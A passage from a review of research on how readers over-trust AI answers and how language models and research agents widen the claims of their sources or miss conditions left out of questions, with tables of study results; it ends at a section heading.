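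b(x | x′, f).

The belief b(x | x′, f) is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′. If b(x | f) is the person's belief before seeing that answer, the change in belief is b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f). Here x′ would be the question about walking and x the one about insulin.

These beliefs matter because they determine where people use a model. A standard test fixes the questions in advance and counts the right answers. In practice, people choose the questions, and they tend to choose ones that they expect the model to get right. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance as

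Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of a person's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model increases t. But it also changes h, because people who see it do well will start asking it other things.

A more capable model can do worse when users overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, strangely, not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. The user sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it those ten questions, and gets ten right answers. The user then sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem, assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, which is easier, and gives it all 30 questions. It gets 20 right, so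 accuracy drops from 100% to 67%.

The second model gives the user ten more right answers and ten wrong ones, so they are worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. In the terms used for abstention, coverage rose from a third to 100% and selective risk rose from 0 to 33%. Here the user decided which questions to answer, with no help from the model's output.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 test tasks to study how people generalize from a language model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. People don't conclude from a right answer about a sitcom, for example, that a model can add. The researchers had to search for pairs that did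 change people's estimates, and then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict those changes. BERT predicted that a wrong answer is more likely to change someone's expectations about another question (46%) than a right one (32%).

They then used the predicted beliefs to score eight models, all now old, on how well people's expectations would match the models' actual performance. For a user who relies on a model whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a cautious user who demands 99%, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored best, at 0.392. That gap is small for a test that used 500 sampled pairs of questions and predicted rather than observed beliefs, so the exact order could be partly luck, but GPT-4 no longer had the clear lead it had at the lower threshold.

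Readers can go wrong because a model's abilities can be uneven in ways they don't expect. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2 worked out which position a soccer player ended up in after a series of swaps with teammates, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models. That would explain the mistake about calculus, since a person who can do the harder kind can nearly always do the easier one.

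The inference can also carry over between tasks that have little in common. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

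Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would prescribe. They were also more likely to let the AI answer when they believed it was accurate. So a user who starts with the assistant's best subject may delegate too much in its worst one, and will be slow to correct the mistake even when shown the right answers, which real users seldom see.

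Someone who knows little about a system can reasonably take good work on one task as weak evidence about another, so Biswas and colleagues are too strict when they say that a rational person would have carried over nothing. The evidence suggests that experience did carry over, and that the 3 points don't just reflect optimists who give high estimates every time. The order of tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next estimate when the researchers left the earlier beliefs out of the calculation.

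The experiments by Vafa and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues measure beliefs about competence, not the scope of an answer. A user can misjudge an assistant's competence and still understand whom each answer covers. To correct that misjudgment, the assistant would need to say something about itself, such as "I'm much less reliable on doses than on general advice".

### How far people trust the answer itself

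*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of models' answers with the models' internal probabilities. Participants saw a question with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

People's estimates were much further from the true accuracy than the models' were, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. People were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, which the researchers call the discrimination gap. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, while people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. With GPT-3.5, the average calibration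 error was about 29 percentage points both for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic and for those who didn't.

Some of the excess trust may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM2 50%. A participant used to easier questions would have expected higher accuracy. But that can't explain the discrimination gap, because trusting all the answers too much doesn't affect how someone ranks them.

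In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. This could matter for scope signals, because stating a limit makes an answer longer. Three sentences of conditions might narrow the range of cases the answer seems to cover but, through their length alone, make the reader surer of the rest. This is a guess, since the experiment varied explanations rather than limits, but it's a reason to keep a scope signal short.

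The researchers then estimated the effect of wording that always matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it did. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions got no better. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. A scope signal might be more useful, since the parent may not be able to judge a claim about blood sugar but does know which type of diabetes their son has.

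The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited people fluent in English and in French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. They saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. When the opening sounded certain, participants relied on the reply 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

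GPT-4o used more weak expressions in Japanese than in English, but participants relied more on Japanese answers at every level of expressed certainty, including hedged ones. Phrases like "I think" are so common in Japanese that readers may treat them as politeness. To estimate the risk in each language, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate at which people relied on certain-sounding answers by the share of GPT-4o's certain-sounding answers that were wrong. The result was 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. Neither figure is a count of observed mistakes, since the error rates came from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia.

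Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is…", even more than on emphatic ones. So readers tend to take an answer as confident when it doesn't say how confident it is. The generics experiments suggest that readers also take a claim to apply widely when it has no stated limits.

### What disclaimers and stated doubts change

If readers assume too much when an answer states no limits, the obvious remedy is to state them, and some experiments suggest that this works. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that disclaimers inside an AI tutor's replies may make students less likely to over-rely on it when its advice is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites two other studies. In one, Metzger and colleagues reduced excessive trust with plain-language disclaimers about a model's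 limitations. In the other, Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" was less effective.

The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues was less encouraging. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw one uncertainty score for each answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the doubtful words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

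None of the three displays improved accuracy. Participants got on average 65.7% of the questions right without any uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. The study was large enough to detect only fairly big effects, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

The displays did change behaviour, in ways a designer might not want. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the researchers found no sign that the increase was confined to its correct answers. Scoring each step of the reasoning left agreement unchanged, but people checked less. They clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear display of doubts lets people judge the answer from the screen, so they feel less need to look elsewhere. The displays also looked quite different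 from one another, with the step scores shown in an interactive diagram, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these effects.

A general disclaimer on every answer may do even less. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages about finance, health and AI, some with a disclaimer such as "This is general information, not medical advice." The disclaimer appeared in small or bold type at the end, or in a banner at the top. Its placement had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 across all the passages, and some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

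This is weak evidence that disclaimers fail, and even weaker evidence for the title's claim that they create overconfidence. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, so the ratings are a poor measure of influence. Todkar also relied entirely on self-reports and didn't observe whether participants checked or acted on anything.

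The content of the messages helps explain the mixed results. "May be inaccurate" applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help a reader decide which ones to check. Red shading marks particular words, but only by how unsure the model was when it produced them. The researchers never told one group whom an answer covered and then counted how often people applied it to someone else, so the results can't show whether adding "in adults with type 2 diabetes" would help the parent.

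*Is That Clear?* (2026) studied clarifying questions, which an assistant asks before it answers. When the answer then broke one of the user's requirements, people were more likely to accept it if the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than if it was elsewhere. For example, someone who has just told an assistant their budget may be less likely to notice that the recommended laptop exceeds it. People seem to assume that the assistant has dealt with the conditions it asked about.

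A stated limit could also make readers less likely to ask about other limits. If the assistant adds "in adults with type 2 diabetes" but the trials included only men, the parent's neighbour, a woman with type 2 diabetes, has less reason to ask who was in them than if the assistant had stated no limit.

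## How summaries widen the claims of their sources

Researchers usually state the limits of their results, so an assistant summarizing a study seldom has to work them out and only has to include them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how well ten language models did this. In 4,900 summaries, most of the models tended to state results more broadly than the original texts did.

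### How the study counted widened claims

The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*. Some models also summarized 100 full articles about clinical studies. Four of the models were popular in January 2024, and the other six were newer ones that the researchers tested in March 2025.

Coders then looked for three markers in how each text stated its results. The first is a generic claim, such as "parental warmth is protective", where the source gave a quantity or described particular participants. The second is the present tense, as when "the treatment was effective" becomes "the treatment is effective". The third is a recommendation. If the source reports that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from a therapy, the summary might advise doctors to offer it.

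A text counted as "generalized" if it had at least one marker and "restricted" if it had none. A model overgeneralized when it turned a restricted source into a generalized summary. Two coders did the main coding. A third, who didn't know which texts came from models, recoded 100 of the texts, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### The dulaglutide summary

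One abstract reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes. The model kept the age group and the diagnosis, but Peters and Chin-Yee quote the trial's own conclusion, which also included:

- the dose, 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week;
- the duration, 26 weeks;
- the comparator, a placebo;
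- the patients' other treatment, since the trial took youths with or without metformin or basal insulin;
- the lack of any effect on body mass index (BMI).

Without the comparator, a doctor can't tell whether dulaglutide beat another drug or only a placebo injection. Without the duration, a parent may assume the benefit lasts for years. The BMI result is a separate finding and doesn't limit where the other one holds, but leaving it out lets readers assume that "effective" includes weight loss. They may well do so, since doctors prescribe related drugs for that purpose. The model also added the word "safe", which does not appear in the quoted conclusion.

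### Results by model

The table gives the number of generalized summaries per 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts were themselves generalized. The odds ratios come from the study's regression on abstract summaries, which adjusts for prompt, temperature and repeated testing.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy | Odds ratio against the abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 | 1.7 (not significant) |
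| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested | 2.6 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | 0.9 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 | 9.0 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | 2.4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 | 39.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | 2.3 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 | 3.2 |

An odds ratio can sound more dramatic than the counts because it compares odds. The odds that a medical abstract was generalized were 20 to 80, or 0.25. For LLaMA 3.3's summaries, they were 89 to 11, or 8.1, which is 32 times as high before any adjustment. The number of generalized texts was only about four and a half times as high, at 89 compared with 20.

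Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to generalize, and that none of the three Claude models was. But ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, produced 41 generalized summaries, only one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 40 were twice the number of generalized abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value was 0.047, above the threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set for this analysis to allow for multiple tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 5.5, so the model may have widened claims a good deal.

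The result for Claude 2 is more convincing, but its summaries weren't all faithful either. Across all 200 abstracts, it widened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13, which cancelled out in the comparison. Most other models seldom narrowed a conclusion. ChatGPT-4o, for example, widened 48 of 100 and narrowed 3.

The researchers also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. This is mostly true within families. LLaMA rose from 51 to 89, and Claude from 19 to 31 to 40. The GPT models rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5.

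The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short, expert-written summaries of medical research for clinicians. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized, but the models' summaries did. The odds of generalizing were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This figure pools three models with widely varying odds ratios of 2.1 for GPT-4 Turbo (when used through its programming interface), 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model.

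### Prompts and temperature

Adding the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" to the prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalized summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's generalized summaries rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, falling from 31 to 24. Another prompt, which told the models to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

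Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they say this is untested. Summary length could be a simpler explanation. A summary counted as generalized if it contained even one broad sentence, so a prompt that led to longer summaries would have given the models more chances to write one. The regression did not adjust for length.

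Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, had a larger effect. The odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely word, than at 0.7. Developers can lower the temperature, but many chat websites don't let users change it.

### Why models might widen claims

Models may pick up the habit from their training text, since researchers do overstate their results. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a tool to detect this, using more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence from machine-learning papers. But overstatement in papers doesn't show that models learned it there. Training text also can't easily explain why the Claude models, which presumably learned from similar material, widened fewer claims than most of the other models.

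*SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" held steady. This is consistent with authors letting models remove their hedges, and later models may train on the edited text. However, the finding is about hedging, not about how broadly the abstracts state their claims.

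The other main explanation is preference training, in which the people who compare answers may favour ones that sound sure and apply to many readers. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. Readers from various scientific fields found a model's simplified summary easier to understand than the original in 73 of 92 judgements, but the simplified versions sometimes replaced exact terms such as "NP-hard" with vaguer ones. If raters favour answers that are easier to read, they may also be favouring less precise ones.

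People don't seem to like broad claims in themselves. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, people clearly disfavoured generics for reporting results, whereas ChatGPT-5 preferred them. The researchers suggest that models may overrate the credibility of generics, perhaps because developers train the models to trust scientific sources.

Peters and Chin-Yee also point to ChatGPT-4.5, which widened fewer claims than most of the newer models. It was still a "research preview", and they reason that OpenAI may not have finished tuning it to please users. But this is only one model, and a preview can go through preference training too. The study compared only released models, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would have the same model summarize the same abstracts before and after preference training.

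### Are the wider claims mistakes?

Grawitch accepts the counts but doubts that every widened claim they include is an error. In his post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, he points out that the study treats the source's wording as the only standard. A summary of one statin trial might state that statins prevent heart attacks, which is wider than the trial's conclusion but supported by many other trials. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not check whether the evidence justified the wider claims.

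They reply that someone who asks for a summary of a text wants to know what is in that text. This seems right whenever the reader will treat the summary as a report of what the study found. A doctor comparing several trials, for example, needs to know what each one covered, even if the general statement is true. But the standard is too lenient when a study's own conclusion is inflated, because a model that copies that conclusion faithfully gets a perfect score.

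Grawitch also argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, that researchers interpret their results more freely in discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to do some interpreting too. The medical abstracts were cautious, but 88 of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals already generalized. When models received whole articles, including the discussion sections, their odds of generalizing were still 6.7 times those of the articles.

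One objection is that a change of tense may be harmless. It is stronger than it first appears, because for the four older models the main measure is in effect a count of tense changes. By the study's definition, a generic is in the present tense, so a summary that contains one also has the tense marker. Under every prompt, the number of summaries these models widened equals the number that moved from past to present tense. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, widened 41 of 200 summaries by either count.

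Some of those changes matter little. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of one kind, and a model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Others are more serious. In a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This turns a correlation into a cause, though the study of these summaries lists it as a change of tense.

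In the rating experiments on generics, readers took past-tense claims only slightly more narrowly than present-tense ones, or no more narrowly. A change of tense alone therefore widens a claim slightly at most, so 41 such changes are not equivalent to 41 cases like dulaglutide. The measure can also miss real widening. GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 summaries, but at least ten of these didn't count because the abstract already had a present-tense conclusion.

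Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the human comparison has a limit too. The writers at *NEJM Journal Watch* are experts addressing other experts, and a university press office might generalize far more. For example, Utrecht University's announcement of the study has a headline in the present tense, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, and its opening describes the widened conclusions as "inaccurate", although the study did not assess whether they were accurate.

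Still, the experts' summaries show that a writer can shorten these articles without widening their claims. Summaries for the public should not be held to a looser standard, since laypeople are less likely than clinicians to notice a missing condition.

### Tests on later models

Developers have since replaced all ten models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-marker test on models from late 2025 or 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their summaries did not reliably widen the source's claims, a result he calls an anecdote. He used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and a paper about overgeneralization may well lead a model to summarize more carefully.

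Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) ran the closest later test, on a harder task. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, they studied systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. They looked for "smoothed" conclusions, which have some support in the cited sources but are stronger or broader than those sources, taken together, warrant.

For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches for exceptions and contrary results. A third model groups this evidence by topic, and a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the smoothing is serious enough to mislead. This method partly answers Grawitch's objection, because it checks claims against the evidence in the sources instead of relying on the claims' grammar.

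On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One report lost the scope of its sources when it described a whole family of neural networks as cheaper to run and less prone to overfitting (learning quirks of the training data). The sources supported lower training costs only for some image models in particular comparisons, and indicated that such models can overfit more when data is scarce.

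These percentages may be too high. A human annotator who rescored a sample gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions the judge had flagged. The scores also mix excess confidence with excess scope, so they don't show how often scope alone was the problem. But the gap between Claude and GPT models is a reason not to rely on Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to use Claude for summaries. That advice was based on older models doing a simpler task.

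The wording of the request also seems to matter. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two methods looked more promising. Such a question assumes that one method is better, and the systems tended to drop qualifications to justify their choice.

Widening was much rarer when models answered from medical guidelines. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to back each claim with an exact quotation. A judge model then checked for claims that went beyond their quotations, including "scope inflation", such as applying advice for people with diabetes to all patients. It found 115 cases of scope inflation among about 7,000 claims with quotations (1.6%), with between 3 and 12 cases per model. The models inflated the strength of advice, for example from "should" to "must", more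 than twice as often.

The difference from the 2025 results is partly due to the task. Guidelines already consist largely of present-tense recommendations, so two of the three markers would rarely show up as changes. The judge also gave each faulty claim only one label, by far the most common being for details missing from the quotation, so some of those claims may also have had inflated scope. Even so, the result suggests that current models can keep track of the patient group when the source names it clearly and they have to quote it.

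### Remedies

Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers silently add an instruction to report results in the past tense. They didn't test this, and the instruction could improve the score without helping the reader. For example, "Dulaglutide was an effective and safe treatment for youths with type 2 diabetes" has none of the three markers but still leaves out the dose, the duration, the placebo, the other treatments and the BMI result.

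A check for missing conditions would address the problem more directly. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that automates reviews of medical research, scans its drafts for 12 kinds of overclaim. One is advice for "all patients with cancer" when the study covered a single type of breast cancer, and another is a claim of "long-term" benefit after only 12 months of follow-up. To catch these, the scan has to compare the draft's wording with what the study covered.

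Asking a model the same question several times and looking for disagreement is unlikely to reveal widened claims. Peters and Chin-Yee got stable results when they repeated their test. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found that in 99% of the cases with an error in financial summaries, all the repeated answers had the same meaning, so a standard measure of disagreement detected nothing. These errors were not limited to widened claims, but a model that drops the same condition every time would also pass such a check.

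The most promising results come from Singha Roy and colleagues. They noticed that the research agents rarely opened the documents they cited (19% for GPT Luna and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5). The agents mostly worked from search excerpts, so they could easily miss limits stated further down in the documents. The researchers had both models write their reports again with the full documents, with instructions to match claims to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

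| | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Unlike the accuracy prompt of 2025, these instructions did no harm on their own, and they worked best when the model had the full text. That makes sense, since a model can't restore a condition missing from the text it was given. But having the text isn't enough. LLaMA 3.3 was given the dulaglutide abstract and still left out the conditions.

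One of the improved reports covered how an AI system can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The original, by Sonnet 5 or Luna, recommended only "soft" protection of what the system had learned, although the sources also supported freezing parts of the network. The new report, written with both the documents and the instructions, listed both options. Reports written this way were 30% to 40% longer than the originals, so readers had to read more to find the limits.

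## What assistants do when a question leaves out a condition

A question is underspecified when it omits a condition that the right answer depends on. A model summarizing a trial can find the trial's limits in the text, but a model answering an underspecified question has no such text to consult. *Wrong with Confidence* includes the example "Of which tribe was this chief?", which the researchers made by deleting Geronimo's name from a trivia question. They kept the original answer, Apache.

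If a user asks which tribe a leader belonged to without naming him, a model that replies "Apache" may have assumed the user meant Geronimo. The answer holds only under that assumption, which the one-word reply doesn't show, and it is wrong if the user meant Sitting Bull, who was Lakota. "Geronimo was an Apache" is three words longer and would let that user see the mismatch at once.

More knowledge wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose 60% of the people who send this question mean Geronimo and the rest mean chiefs of other tribes. A model that can correctly name every chief's tribe but always answers about Geronimo will still give 40% of them a wrong answer.

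Longer outputs can depend on several guesses. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of code written by language models. Every task involved at least two design choices that the request left open and the model didn't report, such as the format of the data or what the program does after an error. The average was 3.8. If a program depends on four such choices and the model guesses each one correctly 80% of the time, independently, all four will suit the user in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases.

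### Deleting one name from a question

In May 2026, *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the main person, place or thing it was about. The table shows how the models responded.

| | Complete question | Name removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
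| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the models answered rather than asking for clarification, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. They asked for clarification about a third of the time, so wrong answers did not become more common overall.

Those two error rates come from different sets of questions, since the models skipped many more of the incomplete ones. A fairer comparison uses the 469 cases in which the same model answered both versions of a question. The model got only the incomplete version wrong in 97 of these cases, and only the complete version wrong in 20. The error rate was therefore 16 percentage points higher on the incomplete versions, so the skipped questions don't explain the increase.

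"Wrong" means that a reply didn't match the answer to the original question. A reply that Sitting Bull was Lakota would therefore count as an error even though it's true, and a lucky guess of "Apache" would count as correct. Scoring guesses this way is reasonable, since a user has only one chief in mind. But no real user was asking, and someone who writes "this chief" has usually just mentioned a chief or attached a picture of one.

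Only 27 of the models' 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) named the assumed person or thing or noted that something was missing. The researchers counted these by matching text strings, so they may have missed answers that made the assumption clear in passing, as "Geronimo was an Apache" does. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged extra words, and turned the models' reasoning off or down to its lowest setting.

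The results have other limits. The test was in English, used a single cloud service and included no proprietary models. Some shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer, while others barely narrowed it down, so the average combines mild and severe gaps. The effect also varied between models. Gemma 3's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron 3 Super's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models couldn't see, but excluding those questions changes the result little (34.1% against 48.8%).

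### The audit behind the 33.7%

The study nearly reported that these models never ask for clarification. Under its scoring rules, a reply that only requests the missing information counts as an abstention, but the two raters had marked many such replies as incorrect. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.853) partly because they shared this mistake. Both raters marked as incorrect all 19 such replies in the sample they both scored.

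With help from an AI assistant, the researchers then reviewed 468 replies that contained the language of clarification or refusal, and relabelled 247 of them as abstentions. Of these, 238 were replies to incomplete questions. They account for all but one of the 239 replies counted in the 33.7% clarification rate. Without the audit, that rate would have been close to zero, and the error rate on incomplete questions could have been as high as 68% instead of 52.0%. An earlier release of the study contained figures from before the audit.

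A benchmark with no category for "asked a sensible question" would make the same mistake on a larger scale. Checking whether raters agree can't reveal the mistake, because agreement only shows that they applied the same rule.

### Questions that real users left incomplete

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, avoided the artificial gap that deleting a name creates by using 653 questions with pictures that people had posted on Korean websites. In one, the user asks how to remove "this". The researchers paired each question with a fuller version, which in this case asks how to remove the metal fitting left after taking down a white ceiling hook.

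GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the fuller ones. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, went from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web raised its score on the original questions by 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points it gained from the fuller wording alone, and searching can't reveal what the user meant by "this".

These gains probably overstate the harm done by leaving things unsaid, though. Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote the fuller versions, and in them it described the picture and included names it had looked up, such as the titles of games. A small model that couldn't recognize the game was therefore given its name, which may be why the small models gained most.

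### Well-cited reports that miss the question

Missing conditions can be harder to notice in a long report than in a one-word answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built UNDERSPEC-DR to test this in deep research agents, the same kind of web-searching system that often smoothed its sources' conclusions.

In a study of what people leave out of their questions, three junior researchers were asked to use the report-writing agent DR Tulu for two weeks and to rewrite each question until the report satisfied them. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question contained information missing from the first. The first question lacked scope (a period, place, population or field) in 45% of the 176 pairs, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as a comparison the user wanted, in 33%. Some lacked more than one.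 The sample is small, and the researchers shared only the conversations in which the first report had disappointed them, so the 45% isn't an estimate of how often people omit scope in general.

Wen and colleagues then deleted the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each report by how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. These are the average scores on ResearchQA, one of the benchmarks. The best possible score is 1.

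| Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Scope, terms and preferences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.615 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.466 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.681 | 0.334 |

The falls were smaller on the other two benchmarks. On ScholarQA-Bench, removing scope made a significant difference to only one agent.

Leaving a condition out of a question does damage only if the answer depends on it. One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsil surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question was about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. DR Tulu's report got full marks with or without "moderate-to-severe" in the question, because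 it discussed severe eczema either way.

The missing information hurt the reports' relevance much more than their citations. Wen and colleagues measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany. With all three kinds of information missing, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant. A reader who checks the sources of the tranexamic acid report may find that they support it, since everything it says about coughing up blood can be true.

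Wen and colleagues conclude that incomplete questions don't cause more hallucination. The evidence for this is narrower than the conclusion, because it covers only cited claims, by two agents, on two of the benchmarks. (About half of DR Tulu's citations also failed to support its claims even when the question was complete.)

The researchers sorted the agents' responses to incomplete questions into three groups. An agent could ask the user for the missing information, state an assumption and carry on, or show no sign of noticing the gap, which the researchers call "unaware". The responses on ResearchQA divided as follows:

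| Agent | Information removed | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Scope | 0.0% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| DR Tulu | All three kinds | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | Scope | 1.7% | 5.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | All three kinds | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Scope | 0.0% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | All three kinds | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

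Stated assumptions were much more common on DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 each stated them in over 40% of the runs without scope. The published split doesn't include complete questions, so the agents might have stated some of those assumptions anyway.

### Do stated assumptions make reports worse?

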